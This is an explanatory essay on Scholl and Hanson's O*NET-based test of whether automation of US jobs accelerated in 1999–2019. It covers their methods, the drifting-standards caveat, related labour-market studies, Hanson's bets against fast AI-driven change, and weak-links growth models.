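# Scholl and Hanson's "Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis"

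## What claim did Scholl and Hanson test, and with what data?

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson tested whether machines had begun to take over American jobs faster than before, or in a different pattern. They examined official data on 832 occupations from 1999 to 2019 and found no sign of either.

Scholl and Hanson posted the working paper on December 10, 2019 and revised it at the end of the month. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and also had a post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at the time. Scholl was at the Pardee RAND Graduate School in California. Hanson presented the paper on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Automation: So Far, Business As Usual* (2019). A much shorter version followed in the journal *Economics Letters*, as he told his readers in *No Recent Automation Revolution* (2020).

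### The predictions of 2013 to 2019

Hanson says people have been talking about an automation revolution since at least 2013. That September, in *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk of "computerisation", their word for automation by computer-controlled equipment. Computers had already replaced much routine work, such as bookkeeping and telephone operating. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning and mobile robots would now extend automation to work that follows no fixed procedure. They expected legal writing and truck driving to be automated soon, but thought humans would still do the work of persuading people.

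Frey and Osborne's 47 percent was an estimate of what technology could do, over a period they left vague (perhaps a decade or two). It was not a forecast of unemployment, and they acknowledged that many other things affect whether a firm automates. People who repeated the number often left out these qualifications.

By late 2019, published estimates of American job losses to automation ranged from 10 to 47 percent, according to Axios' *Automation is 2020's least understood issue* (2019). Andrew Yang built much of his presidential campaign on the subject, while Elizabeth Warren called the automation story a good one that was "not really true". At the Democratic debate of October 15, the moderator, Erin Burnett, said that automation could eliminate about a quarter of the country's jobs within ten years, and six of the twelve candidates responded to the point. Hanson uses the exchange as his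 example of the prevailing view. Burnett had misstated a finding from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Brookings' *Automation isn't the only trend affecting workers* (2019) corrected her a few days later, explaining that a quarter of jobs faced high exposure to automation but that not all of the people in them would lose their work.

Nobody could check these forecasts against actual outcomes. Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019), in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?*, also from Brookings, conceded that forecasters had relied on case studies or experts' subjective assessments, in part because few firms had yet adopted the technologies. Scholl and Hanson instead studied existing automation, which they could check using people's reports of how automated jobs already were.

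### Turning the claim into a test

Scholl and Hanson framed the automation revolution hypothesis as the claim that new technology, above all machine learning, is pushing job automation and the related job losses well above their earlier trend. A claim about the near future is hard to test with data on the recent past, so Hanson relies on the premise that most revolutions grow out of precursor trends rather than appear suddenly. If a revolution was under way by 2019, it should have left some trace. Without that premise, twenty years without such a trace would be weak evidence about the next ten.

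Hanson argues that a revolution driven by a new kind of technology should change the total amount of automation, how fast it grows, and which kinds of jobs employers automate. The change in kinds of jobs is the most telling sign, because older machinery can spread faster simply by getting cheaper, while a technology with new abilities should appear in different kinds of jobs.

An article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked employment since 1999 in occupations that writers on automation often cite, and found little support for a general acceleration of job loss. But employment in an occupation rises and falls for many reasons. Scholl and Hanson wanted a measure of automation itself for all kinds of jobs, which an American database provides.

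### O*NET and its automation question

O*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of about 900 US occupations. It succeeded the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which was last revised in 1991. It includes many ratings for each occupation, such as how much time workers spend bending or twisting, how free they are to make decisions, and how much mathematics they need to know.

One O*NET item reads "How automated is the job?" Answers are scored from 1 to 5, for not at all, slightly, moderately, highly and completely automated. An occupation's reported automation is its average score. Most scores are low. The average across 894 occupations is 2.08, just above "slightly automated", according to Singulariki's *Degree of Automation*, a page on an unofficial site that displays O*NET data. The question doesn't name any technology, so in principle it can cover AI, robots and all others. Respondents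 decide for themselves what counts as "highly" automated, and that standard may change over the years.

Scholl and Hanson call these scores "expert reports", which is a little misleading because most of them come from people who do the job. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, explain that O*NET usually surveys 20 to 40 workers per occupation, and uses "occupational experts" for small occupations that are hard to reach with a sample survey. According to O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), the program finds the workers by sampling business establishments and then people employed there. Professional job analysts supply ratings for a different part of the database, the questionnaires on abilities and skills.

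Workers began filling in the questionnaire that contains the automation item in 2003. Before that, analysts appear to have supplied the ratings. A bibliography from O*NET (2021) lists an October 2001 technical report on how to match answers on the original "analyst" form of this questionnaire with those on its replacement. If so, a comparison of 1999 with 2019 is partly a comparison of analysts with workers, and the change of rater could explain part of any shift in the scores.

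### 1,505 reports on 832 occupations

According to Freeman and his co-authors, each annual O*NET release updates roughly a hundred occupations and carries over the old ratings for the other eight hundred. By 2019 most occupations had been rated twice, some once and some three times, at irregular intervals.

Scholl and Hanson's dataset has 1,505 reports of automation for 832 occupations, or about 1.8 per occupation. That is plenty for comparing occupations with each other, but not much for tracking changes within an occupation over time. A typical occupation has only two reports, and an occupation with one report can't show any change. Since each occupation's first report serves only as a starting point, the dataset allows at most 673 before-and-after comparisons for the whole country over twenty years.

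Besides reported automation, Scholl and Hanson used O*NET's other ratings of job features. The revised paper's abstract puts the number of these features at 251, while Hanson's first blog post puts it at 153. The revision may account for the difference. O*NET does not update the data from all its questionnaires at the same time, so a job may get a new automation report without new ratings of its other features. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, one recent release included new abilities and skills data for 101 occupations, but new data from the questionnaire with the automation item for only 80.

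Scholl and Hanson filled such gaps by interpolation, estimating each missing value from the known values around it. In the simplest version, if a feature scored 2.0 in 2005 and 3.0 in 2015, its value for 2010 is 2.5. Freeman and colleagues used this linear version for the same problem. The method is reasonable, but it spreads any change evenly over the years between two surveys, so a sudden jump in 2013 would appear as a gradual rise from 2005 to 2015.

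The last variables are pay and employment in each occupation, which usually come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Employment Statistics. Freeman and colleagues joined those figures to O*NET using shared occupation codes, and note that the two merge easily but not completely.

### The two vulnerability metrics

Scholl and Hanson also wanted to know how expert predictions compared with the record, so they included two metrics that rate how vulnerable each occupation is to future automation. Hanson does not name them in his posts. They are probably Frey and Osborne's probabilities and "Suitability for Machine Learning", the two obvious candidates in 2019, both of which use O*NET.

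According to Michael Handel's slides for the Technequality project, Frey and Osborne began with a seminar of machine learning researchers, who labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not with the leading technology of the day. The researchers labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Frey and Osborne then picked nine O*NET variables that represented the current bottlenecks to automation and trained an algorithm to reproduce the 70 labels from them. They applied the algorithm to all 702 occupations, giving each a probability of belonging to the automatable group based on how closely its nine scores resembled that group's. The 47 percent is the share of employment in occupations with a probability of at least 70 percent. As Handel points out, the original labels were expert judgement, not data on what anyone had automated, so the algorithm extends the seminar's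 opinions to 632 more occupations without testing them.

The other measure, from Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock's *What Can Machines Learn* (2018), starts from tasks. They scored 18,156 tasks in O*NET for how well machine learning could do them, then combined the task scores into a score for each occupation. Their checklist has 23 criteria, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*. The results were less dramatic than Frey and Osborne's. Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but few consisted entirely of them, and employers would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that machine learning would affect different occupations than earlier waves of automation did. This finding is useful to Scholl and Hanson because their test could detect such a shift.

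Frey and Osborne calculated their scores by applying a formula to nine O*NET variables, and Scholl and Hanson's job features come from the same database. The scores could therefore easily lose their predictive power once the analysis includes those features, even if the experts had judged well.

### Seven questions and how a regression answers them

Hanson's first post lists what he and Scholl set out to learn. In slightly plainer words:

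1. Do pay and employment, the two features that basic theory points to, predict how automated a job is?
2. Do expert judgements about future automation predict which jobs were already automated?
3. How well do all the available features together predict a job's automation?
4. Did the predictors change over the two decades?
5. How much did the average level of automation change?
6. When a job's automation changed, did its pay or employment change too?
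7. Does the answer to that depend on other features of the job?

The main tests of the hypothesis are whether the level of automation rose and whether its predictors changed. The questions about changes in pay and employment address the job losses that an automation revolution is supposed to cause.

The basic tool is regression. To see whether pay and employment predict automation, one writes

reported automation = a + b × pay + c × employment + error

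and has a computer find the values of a, b and c that make the squared errors, added up over all the reports, as small as possible. If b comes out positive, better-paid jobs are more automated than worse-paid jobs with the same employment. A standard calculation then shows how often chance alone would produce a b that large, and if the answer is "rarely", economists call the result significant. Further features go in as further terms. Each coefficient then describes the difference that one feature makes among jobs that are alike in all the others, which is how a predictor can look important by itself and fade once better ones join it.

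The results are reported using R² and standard deviations. R², or variance explained, is the share of the differences between occupations that a model accounts for. It is 0 if the model does no better than guessing the overall average for every job, and 1 if it gets every job exactly right. In Scholl and Hanson's models, it ranges from about 0.15 to about 0.55. The standard deviation measures how widely occupations spread around their average, which helps show how large a change over time is. For example, if the standard deviation of reported automation were 0.6 points on the five-point scale, a rise of a third of a standard deviation would be 0.2 points. That would move a job above some jobs with similar scores, but it is much smaller than the gap between "slightly" and "moderately" automated.

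Other things equal, well-paid and common jobs should be more automated. Suppose a machine for some job costs F to develop and install, N people do the job at a wage of w, and the machine saves a fraction s of the wage bill. Automation saves money overall when s × w × N is greater than F. Higher wages and more workers both raise the saving, while the cost of developing the machine stays roughly the same.

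Other research fits both halves of this. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2019) used patents and wage data from 41 countries and found that a 1 percent rise in low-skill wages increases innovation in automation machinery by 2 to 5 percent. On numbers, larger firms automate more tasks in Pablo Mileni Munari's model because they spread the fixed cost over more output, though this result is about firms, not occupations.

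Well-paid jobs often consist of tasks that machines do badly. Frey and Osborne found that the probability of computerisation falls steeply as wages and education rise, and the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce* report somewhat higher scores for machine learning suitability in low-wage work. We would therefore expect more automation of well-paid jobs on cost grounds, but more automation of badly paid jobs on technical grounds, and a simple correlation between pay and automation would mix the two effects. Including both pay and a vulnerability score in the regression helps to separate them, because b then measures the difference in automation between better-paid and worse-paid jobs that the experts rated as equally easy to automate.

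## What did the study find, and how much can its data support?

As the cost argument predicts, better-paid jobs and more common jobs were more automated. So were the jobs that experts had rated as vulnerable to future automation. But pay, employment and the two vulnerability metrics are weak predictors, with a combined R² of about 0.15, according to Scholl and Hanson. The 25 job features that best predict automation have an R² of about 0.55, and the other predictors add little once these features are in the regression.

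Education may be a partial exception. According to the conclusion Hanson quotes in *Automation*, it does not seem to predict automation among jobs with similar pay, employment and vulnerability, but it may still improve predictions based on the 25 features.

Picking the best 25 predictors out of 251 produces some fit by luck. If all 251 were pure noise, the best 25 would still reach an R² of roughly 0.07 with 1,505 independent reports, or about 0.13 if second and third reports on the same occupation add no information. So luck could explain part of the R² of 0.55, but not most of it.

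### What automated jobs have in common

The strongest predictor is an O*NET item called "Pace Determined By Speed Of Equipment", which identifies people who work at a machine's pace. Hanson (2019), in *Automation As Colonization Wave*, lists others. Jobs tend to be more automated if they involve repeating the same tasks, wearing common safety equipment or working indoors in a controlled environment. They tend to be less automated if they involve varied tasks, sensitive hearing, creative thinking, innovation, mathematics or working physically close to other people. Scholl and Hanson attribute this to simple machines being bad at creative and mathematical work, and to the risk that a moving machine could hurt people nearby.

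Two other features, frequent letters and memos and good prospects of advancement, are also associated with more automation. Scholl and Hanson suggest that the memos in such jobs are short and standardized, and that jobs with more advancement have results that are easier to measure. These explanations may be right, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. The rest of the list is more convincing because it describes factories and routine clerical work, where one would expect to find the automation of 1999 to 2019.

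Scholl and Hanson found no significant change in which features best predict automation over the period. One can test for such a change by letting each feature's coefficient differ between earlier and later years and checking whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. For example, if machine learning had started to take over creative work, the negative coefficient on creative thinking should have moved towards zero.

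This is the paper's best evidence against a revolution, partly because it doesn't depend on respondents keeping the same standards. If everyone becomes a bit more reluctant to call a job "highly automated", all scores fall by a similar amount and the differences between jobs stay the same. But the test covers all jobs at once, so a new technology that had reached only a dozen occupations would barely affect the result. Hanson acknowledges in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that there may be effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots.

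### A third up, a quarter down

The paper's other main test concerns the level of automation. Average reported automation did not change significantly over the two decades, but the job features did. Applying the regression's coefficients to a job's features in different years gives the level of automation those features predict, which is the job's suitability for automation. Average suitability rose by about a third of a standard deviation, which Hanson calls "actually quite a lot" and attributes to the automation of neighboring tasks.

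If suitability rose and reported automation didn't, then jobs with the same features must have received lower automation scores in later years. Scholl and Hanson's estimate of this fall is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The sum is

change in reported automation = change in suitability + change at constant features

or about 0.33 − 0.25 = 0.08 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

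The 0.25 fall is harder to interpret. Workers' standards may have drifted. A worker in 1999 might have called a job "highly automated" because it involved a computer and a bar code scanner, while a worker in 2019 would think of both as ordinary equipment. If drift explains the whole fall, automation rose by about a third of a standard deviation. If there was no drift, jobs with the same features became less automated, and the net rise was only 0.08 standard deviations.

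Even a third is not an upper limit. New technology would raise automation in jobs whose features had not changed, and a larger drift could hide that increase too. The third row of the table illustrates this with made-up numbers.

| Explanation of the fall of 0.25 | Real change at constant features | Drift | Actual change in automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drift | 0 | −0.25 | +0.33 |
| No drift | −0.25 | 0 | +0.08 |
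| New technology, hidden by larger drift | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.58 |

Scholl and Hanson concede that they cannot rule out drifting standards, and that if standards did drift, automation "may have increased greatly during this period".

Some drift in what people mean by "automated" seems likely. Employers rarely remove machines from a job that still suits them, so a real fall in automation with job features held constant would need a special explanation. Answers to O*NET's other questions also weakly suggest drift. Freeman and colleagues compared workers' answers from around 2005 and around 2015 for 371 occupations, weighted by employment. The share of workers who called their job highly or completely automated fell from 17.4 to 14.3 percent. Over the same decade, the importance of knowing about computers and electronics rose from 2.53 to 2.77 on a five-point scale, the largest increase of any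 field of knowledge they report. They also cite unpublished work by Hu and Freeman in which the average occupation used 12.5 categories of software in 2015 and 15.8 in 2018. Jobs could involve more software and less automation, but a change in meaning seems more plausible.

The rise in suitability is also open to question, since it comes from ratings on loosely defined scales. In Freeman and colleagues' data, the share of workers who said equipment largely set their pace fell from 18.6 to 16.5 percent. Equipment-set pace is Scholl and Hanson's strongest predictor, and its fall implies less suitability, so the rise must come from other features, from occupations outside Freeman and colleagues' sample, or from other years. If it comes from the years around 2003, the switch from analysts' ratings to workers' ratings could account for some of it.

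If people's standards for what counts as "automated" shift by the same amount each year, an acceleration in 2013 would still show up in the reported scores. The shift would hide it only if it sped up at the same time. That could happen, because people may revise their idea of "automated" fastest when they hear most about new machines. The scarcity of data is probably the bigger problem, since two reports per occupation give only an average rate of change and can't show whether that rate increased.

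### From no correlation to "little to fear"

Scholl and Hanson then asked whether jobs that became more automated also saw changes in pay or employment, and found no such relationship. Only one of the six terms in these regressions was significant, with more employment where automation had increased. That result deserves little weight, because six independent tests at the usual 5 percent level have about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of producing at least one false positive.

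Changes in pay and employment tended to predict each other. When employers want more of some kind of worker, both pay and employment rise, whereas a larger supply of workers raises employment and lowers pay. So Scholl and Hanson infer that most changes in these labor markets come from demand. The pattern was weaker for jobs where automation had increased.

The working paper's abstract goes well beyond the null result in suggesting that workers "have little to fear if such a revolution does come". Scholl and Hanson left this out of the abstract and highlights of the *Economics Letters* version, which report only that changes in automation do not predict changes in wages or employment. They were right to drop it, because the data cannot support it.

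One problem is that the scores are noisy, because each usually rests on only a few dozen answers. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale. The average of 30 answers then has a standard error of about 0.18 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such averages is about 0.26. If true changes in automation have a standard deviation of 0.2 points across jobs, most of the variation in measured changes is sampling error. Noise in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero, and in this example the regression would recover only about three-eighths of the true effect. The one-point and 0.2-point figures are assumptions, but the example shows how a real effect could go undetected.

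Each score is also an average over the people who still do the job. In an occupation of 100 workers, 80 might tend machines and answer "highly automated" (4), while 20 handle exceptions and answer "slightly" (2), for an average of 3.6. If better machines then replace the 80, the remaining 20 still answer 2, so reported automation falls by 1.6 points and employment by 80 percent. Although automation eliminated these jobs, the occupation would count in the regression as evidence that less automation goes with fewer jobs, which is the direction of the one significant term.

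Something like this could have happened to many occupations. Michael Handel's 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lists the occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018. The number of telephone operators fell from 50,820 to 5,160, computer operators from 198,500 to 34,700, and word processors and typists from 271,310 to 53,130. Handel could follow only 669 occupations consistently over the period, while the 2000 classification had 821. Occupations that disappear or merge with others are hard to include in any before-and-after comparison, and they may be the ones that automation affected most.

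Comparing occupations also misses effects that spread between them. A typist who loses her job to a word processor may become a receptionist, and if enough typists do this, they hold down receptionists' pay. The loss then appears in an occupation whose own automation has not changed. Growth in an occupation can also hide losses among the people already working in it. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to measure workers' exposure to new technology, and used US administrative data to follow individual earnings. Labor-saving technology predicted lower earnings growth and more job loss for all kinds of workers. Technology that complements labor raised employment and total wages in the occupations it affected, but older and highly paid workers already in those occupations tended to lose.

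Finally, the lack of a correlation doesn't rule out a causal effect. Firms have most reason to automate where wages are rising or demand is growing, so they may automate occupations that would otherwise have gained pay and jobs. If automation then cancels those gains, pay and employment in those occupations change at the average rate, and the correlation is zero. Hanson presumably thinks there is some effect, since he writes that more automation "directly lowers demand for a job".

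Scholl and Hanson themselves say that no automation revolution occurred in the twenty years they studied, so even a perfect null result for that period would be weak evidence about how a revolution would affect workers. Workers may adjust easily when machines take over a few tasks per decade and still suffer if the same change happens in three years.

### Other evidence on the same decades

Freeman and colleagues broadly agree with the null result on employment. They found that an occupation's level of automation in 2005 explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how its share of employment changed by 2015, and the relationship was slightly negative. None of the worker-rated features they tried had a correlation as strong as 0.20 with later changes in employment shares, so none explained as much as 4 percent of the variance. They tested whether jobs that were already automated went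 on to shrink, while Scholl and Hanson tested whether jobs shrank as they became more automated, so the two tests complement each other. Their agreement on the level of automation is weaker evidence, since both teams rely on the same O*NET question. But Freeman and colleagues used only workers' reports from 2003 onwards, so the change of rater can't explain their result.

Handel, who was one of Freeman's co-authors, avoided the O*NET question altogether in his BLS article and counted jobs. He collected 27 occupations that prominent writers had named as threatened by robots and AI. Together they grew by 8.5 percent in 1999–2009 and 7.5 percent in 2008–18. Growth in all jobs slowed more, from 10.5 to 6.6 percent, so the supposedly threatened group went from growing more slowly than average to growing slightly faster. (The two decades come from different data series, which makes small differences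 unreliable.)

The total combines two groups whose growth differed. Employment in the ten occupations that earlier computing had mostly not affected, such as truck drivers, janitors and interpreters, grew by 13.9 percent in 2008–18, up from 10.4 percent in the earlier decade. Growth in the other 17, which include cashiers, telemarketers and computer programmers, slowed from 7.1 to 2.7 percent. Handel attributes much of the weakness in the second group to older technologies and to causes such as offshoring. That fits Scholl and Hanson's finding that the automation of this period was of a traditional kind. Still, automation doesn't always show up in job counts. For example, employment can rise in warehouses that automate if online shopping increases demand enough.

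In *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, Aaronson and Phelan (2020) concluded, by contrast, that the automation of low-wage work had accelerated since the financial crisis. They studied the effects of increases in state minimum wages, which make low-paid workers more expensive for reasons largely unrelated to technology in any one occupation. If employers respond by automating, employment should fall most in routine jobs. So they compared four-year changes in employment between more and less routine occupations, in states that raised the minimum wage and states that didn't.

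In the March 2022 revision of their paper, a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage reduced employment two years later by 2.2 percent in low-wage occupations one standard deviation more routine than average, compared with 0.8 percent in 1999–2009. In the later period, low-wage jobs that depend on dealing with people grew by 2.4 percent after the same increase, but this no longer seemed to make up fully for the losses. The average also combines very different results by race. White and Asian American workers had no overall loss of employment, while the same increase reduced employment among other workers of color by about 6.4 percent.

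The acceleration is less certain than the losses. The estimates of 2.2 and 0.8 have standard errors of 0.6 and 0.4, so the difference between them is close to the usual threshold for significance. When Aaronson and Phelan measure the change from the year before each increase, the estimates become 2.2 and 1.2, and the later period's estimate has a standard error of 1.4, too large to tell the two apart. But a separate Census Bureau survey also shows losses growing in more recent years.

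Even if the acceleration is real, it need not contradict Scholl and Hanson, who looked at all jobs. Aaronson and Phelan found these effects only in occupations that paid less than one and a half times the minimum wage. They also inferred automation from the loss of routine jobs, because no nationally representative data on US automation spending exist. They point to higher minimum wages and, with somewhat weaker evidence, cheaper point-of-sale terminals as causes, neither of which has much to do with machine learning. Higher wages can lead employers to replace people with ordinary machines faster, and that would leave the predictors of automation largely unchanged.

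The conflict over what automation does to workers is more serious. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to automation. Relative wages fell for groups of workers who specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. Because Acemoglu and Restrepo follow groups of workers, they still count a machinist who ends up in a warehouse as part of the group that automation displaced. Scholl and Hanson's regressions follow occupations, so they would not track him after he changed jobs.

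Acemoglu and Restrepo's result is compatible with the finding of "no revolution." The four decades they study begin well before Scholl and Hanson's data, and automation could have had a large effect over that period without accelerating after 2013. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that workers have little to fear, because on Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, automation at its ordinary pace was enough to push whole groups of workers down the wage scale.

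## How does Hanson use the result against forecasts of sudden change from AI?

Scholl and Hanson's paper is about the past, but Hanson also uses it in a dispute about the future. Put together, his posts make an argument with five steps:

1. Most revolutions grow out of earlier trends.
2. A new kind of automation would change the amount, speed and pattern of automation.
3. US data for 1999 to 2019 show no such change.
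4. So no automation revolution was under way by 2019.
5. So a sudden one soon afterwards is less likely than many forecasters think.

The paper supplies the third step and a cautious version of the fourth. In the conclusion that *Automation* quotes, Scholl and Hanson write that their results offer little support for the idea that a revolution is in progress. They allow that one may have begun without yet affecting this sort of data, and that continued tracking may reveal it. Hanson is blunter on the blog. The paper found "no significant change" in what predicts automation, which becomes "no change whatsoever" in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, and he calls the whole story of a revolution "bullshit, at least so far". Neither post quite states the fifth step, which comes from a case against sudden change that he had been making for years.

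### The longer case for slow change

Hanson sees the alarm of the 2010s as one of a series. In *AI Risk, Again* (March 2023), he counts a burst of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s, each following impressive demonstrations. He recalls in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that during one such burst, in 1983, he read about new AI demonstrations, decided that machines must be close to human-level thinking, and left graduate school in physics for nine years of AI research. In his Reason review of Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, he used this history to argue against Ford's claim that this time is different.

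False alarms are a good reason to distrust demonstrations, but they don't explain why change should stay slow. Hanson offered an explanation in "This Time Isn't Different", a late 2014 post excerpted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*. Each job has some level of ability that a machine must reach to displace the people doing it. If those levels are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude, even exponential progress displaces people slowly. For example, if the levels cover 20 orders of magnitude and machines become ten times better every five years, they take over 5 percent of jobs every five years, or about 1 percent a year.

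The argument's weak point is its assumption that jobs are spread evenly across orders of magnitude. If a fifth of all jobs sat within a single order of magnitude, the same rate of progress would automate that fifth in five years. Slow displacement in the past is evidence about the levels that machines have already passed, but much weaker evidence about the levels ahead.

Hanson also argues, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that AI is unlikely to advance in lumps big enough to arrive without much warning. *AI Risk, Again* gives an economic reason for this, that single innovations have nearly always been tiny compared with the world economy. A month later, he argued that "Most AI Fear Is Future Fear" in a post with that title.

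### His bets and his date for human-level AI

Hanson has bet on slow change. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, written in late 2014, he reasoned that if software were about to take over many more jobs, firms would buy far more computer hardware to run it. Computers and electronics had fallen from 2.3 percent of the US economy in 1997 to 1.56 percent in 2012. He offered 20-to-1 odds that this share would not rise above 5 percent by 2025, and one person took $50 of that bet. He also bet Chris Hallquist $1,200 to $100 that labor's share of US income, then about 58 percent, would not fall below 40 percent by 2025.

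On January 1, 2025, Hanson added a note saying that he had won but couldn't find Hallquist. The note doesn't mention the hardware bet. The win is weak evidence for Hanson's view because the threshold was so far away. Labor's share had fallen 6 points in the previous decade and would have had to fall another 18 for him to lose. Even someone who gave that a one-in-five chance should have expected Hanson to win.

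Others have since bet on sudden change at much shorter odds. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. That side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20 percent. Hanson's bet with Hallquist made sense for Hanson only if he put his chance of losing below about 8 percent.

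When GPT-3 and DALL-E were the latest demonstrations, Hanson gave a median of about 2150 for human-level AI and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. Far more money goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI. He thinks it will be time to worry about displacement when AI's fraction of that money gets high.

A median of 2150 now looks much too late. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Charles Jones (2026) reports the evaluator METR's measure of AI progress, which is how long a person would take to do the software projects that AI can complete half the time. That time rose from about 9 seconds in 2020 to 11 minutes in June 2024 and 12 hours by mid-2026. Employers pay for twelve-hour software projects, which wasn't true of most of the demonstrations in Hanson's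 history, so it would be harder for him to dismiss this progress as one more impressive demonstration.

### Automation as a colonization wave

The paper left Hanson puzzled about why jobs had become more suitable for automation although the features that predict automation had stayed the same. He compares automation to settlers spreading across a continent. Clearing land is pointless without neighbors to trade with, so settlement advances mostly along the edge of already settled land. Settlement can continue for a long time without any improvement in farming.

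Hanson counts two tasks as neighbors if the same person tends to do both, if one passes objects or information to the other, or if they happen close together. A task is easier to automate when its inputs are regular, its surroundings are stable and its results are easy to judge. Automating one task tends to improve all three conditions for its neighbors, which makes them easier to automate, and then their own neighbors.

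A hypothetical warehouse employs people to check deliveries, shelve goods, fetch them and pack them. The owner first buys bar code scanners for the deliveries. Every item now has a code and a recorded location, so a computer can list what workers should fetch and in what order. The owner then introduces standard bins and marked aisles because they make this system work better. Since the bins are the same size, a conveyor can carry them to the packing tables. With a steady flow of identical bins and a record of what each contains, a machine can seal and label the boxes. The owner might have been able to buy all these machines at the start for the same price, but reorganizing the building took time. If each step takes three years, the warehouse automates steadily for about a decade with no new technology.

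Hanson credits some of the growth to cheaper computers and better algorithms, and says that much of it "may" come from the wave. Telling these causes apart would require data on machine prices and the order in which each workplace automated its tasks. If the wave dominates, warehouses with standard bins should buy a labeling machine before other warehouses that face the same price. A fall in the machine's price should instead lead many warehouses to buy at about the same time, starting with those that have high wages or large volumes. A better machine, such as a robot that can pick loose goods from untidy shelves, should appear in warehouses that never standardized anything.

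Scholl and Hanson's data contain none of this, because each score is a national average for an occupation. As the wave advances, more people should work at a machine's pace, but in Freeman and colleagues' data the share fell. That is evidence against the story, although Hanson says that his strongest predictor, equipment-set pace, "clearly fits" it.

Automation also need not spread smoothly. Replying to a reader, Hanson agreed that colonization is lumpier on uneven land, as when settlers cross a mountain and reach a pleasant valley. A technology that copes well with irregular inputs could make automation similarly lumpy, because it could be used on a task before the neighboring tasks became regular.

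### Would a revolution have left traces by 2019?

Hanson first had in mind forecasters who thought that a revolution had begun by about 2013. Six years of data are a reasonable test of that claim, subject to the problems with the automation scores, but they cannot show the effects of a technology that employers adopted only after 2019.

The more likely a coming revolution was to leave early traces in the data, the more their absence counts against it. Suppose that in 2019 someone gave a 20 percent chance to an automation revolution by 2030. If half of such revolutions would already have shown up in O*NET, finding no traces lowers the chance to 11 percent. If only one in ten would have shown up, it lowers the chance only to about 18 percent.

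The lower figure is probably closer. O*NET records what employers have installed, and installation can come long after invention. Jones recounts that steam-powered factories had to reorganize production, and sometimes move, before they gained much from electric motors. Laboratory progress would therefore be an earlier sign than workers' reports. In May 2025, Hanson added to *No Recent Automation Revolution* that, according to Scholl, five more years of data don't change the results much. This extends the test, but the same lag applies to the new data.

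*Five Misunderstandings About AI's Labor Impacts* raises the possibility that employment responds very non-linearly to automation. If so, the lack of sudden change in the past would also be a poor guide to the future. Earlier technologies automated only part of the range of human skills, so people could move to work that used the rest. Employment might therefore stay high until machines cover nearly the whole range.

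### Weak links

Jones's essay shows how output could behave in a similar way. He treats production as a chain of tasks, all of them necessary, so that the tasks people still do hold back the total. In the simplest version there are two kinds of task, easy and hard to automate. Let s be the share of the economy that the easy tasks make up at the start, and suppose machines multiply the output of those tasks by x. Total output, starting from 1, becomes

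output = 1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

If x becomes infinite, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Perfectly automating half the economy would double output, and automating 90 percent would multiply it by ten. The gains come late, since going from nothing to 2 percent automation adds 2 percent to output, while going from 90 to 92 percent adds 25 percent. Automation could therefore advance at a constant pace for decades and still sharply accelerate output growth near the end.

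Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a full version of this model and fitted it to US data. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These dates are rough, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic", and their accounting for private business stops in 2023. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), objects that automation will come sooner than they assume, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in their fastest scenario.

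Hanson's approach gets partial support from the model, in which automation spreads through the economy long before growth accelerates. A direct measure of automation should therefore give earlier warning than GDP. But O*NET's measure may have missed a large increase in automation if workers' standards for what counts as automated changed over time.

Hanson's other indicator, AI's share of pay, is a worse one. When tasks are weak links, a task's share of spending shrinks as machines make it cheaper. The machines' total share rises as they take over more tasks but falls as they improve. AI could therefore do a great deal of work and still account for a small fraction of total pay.

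### The gradualist reply and its exception

Gradualists can accept all of this and still expect slow change, because weak links and slow adoption both delay the effects of a powerful technology. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived while US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Jones suggests that the economy may have needed such inventions just to maintain that rate, and AI may simply be the next. He expects the outcome to lie somewhere between this and a large acceleration. (He finished the essay before Anthropic approached him about a job, which he took up on leave from Stanford at the end of June 2026.)

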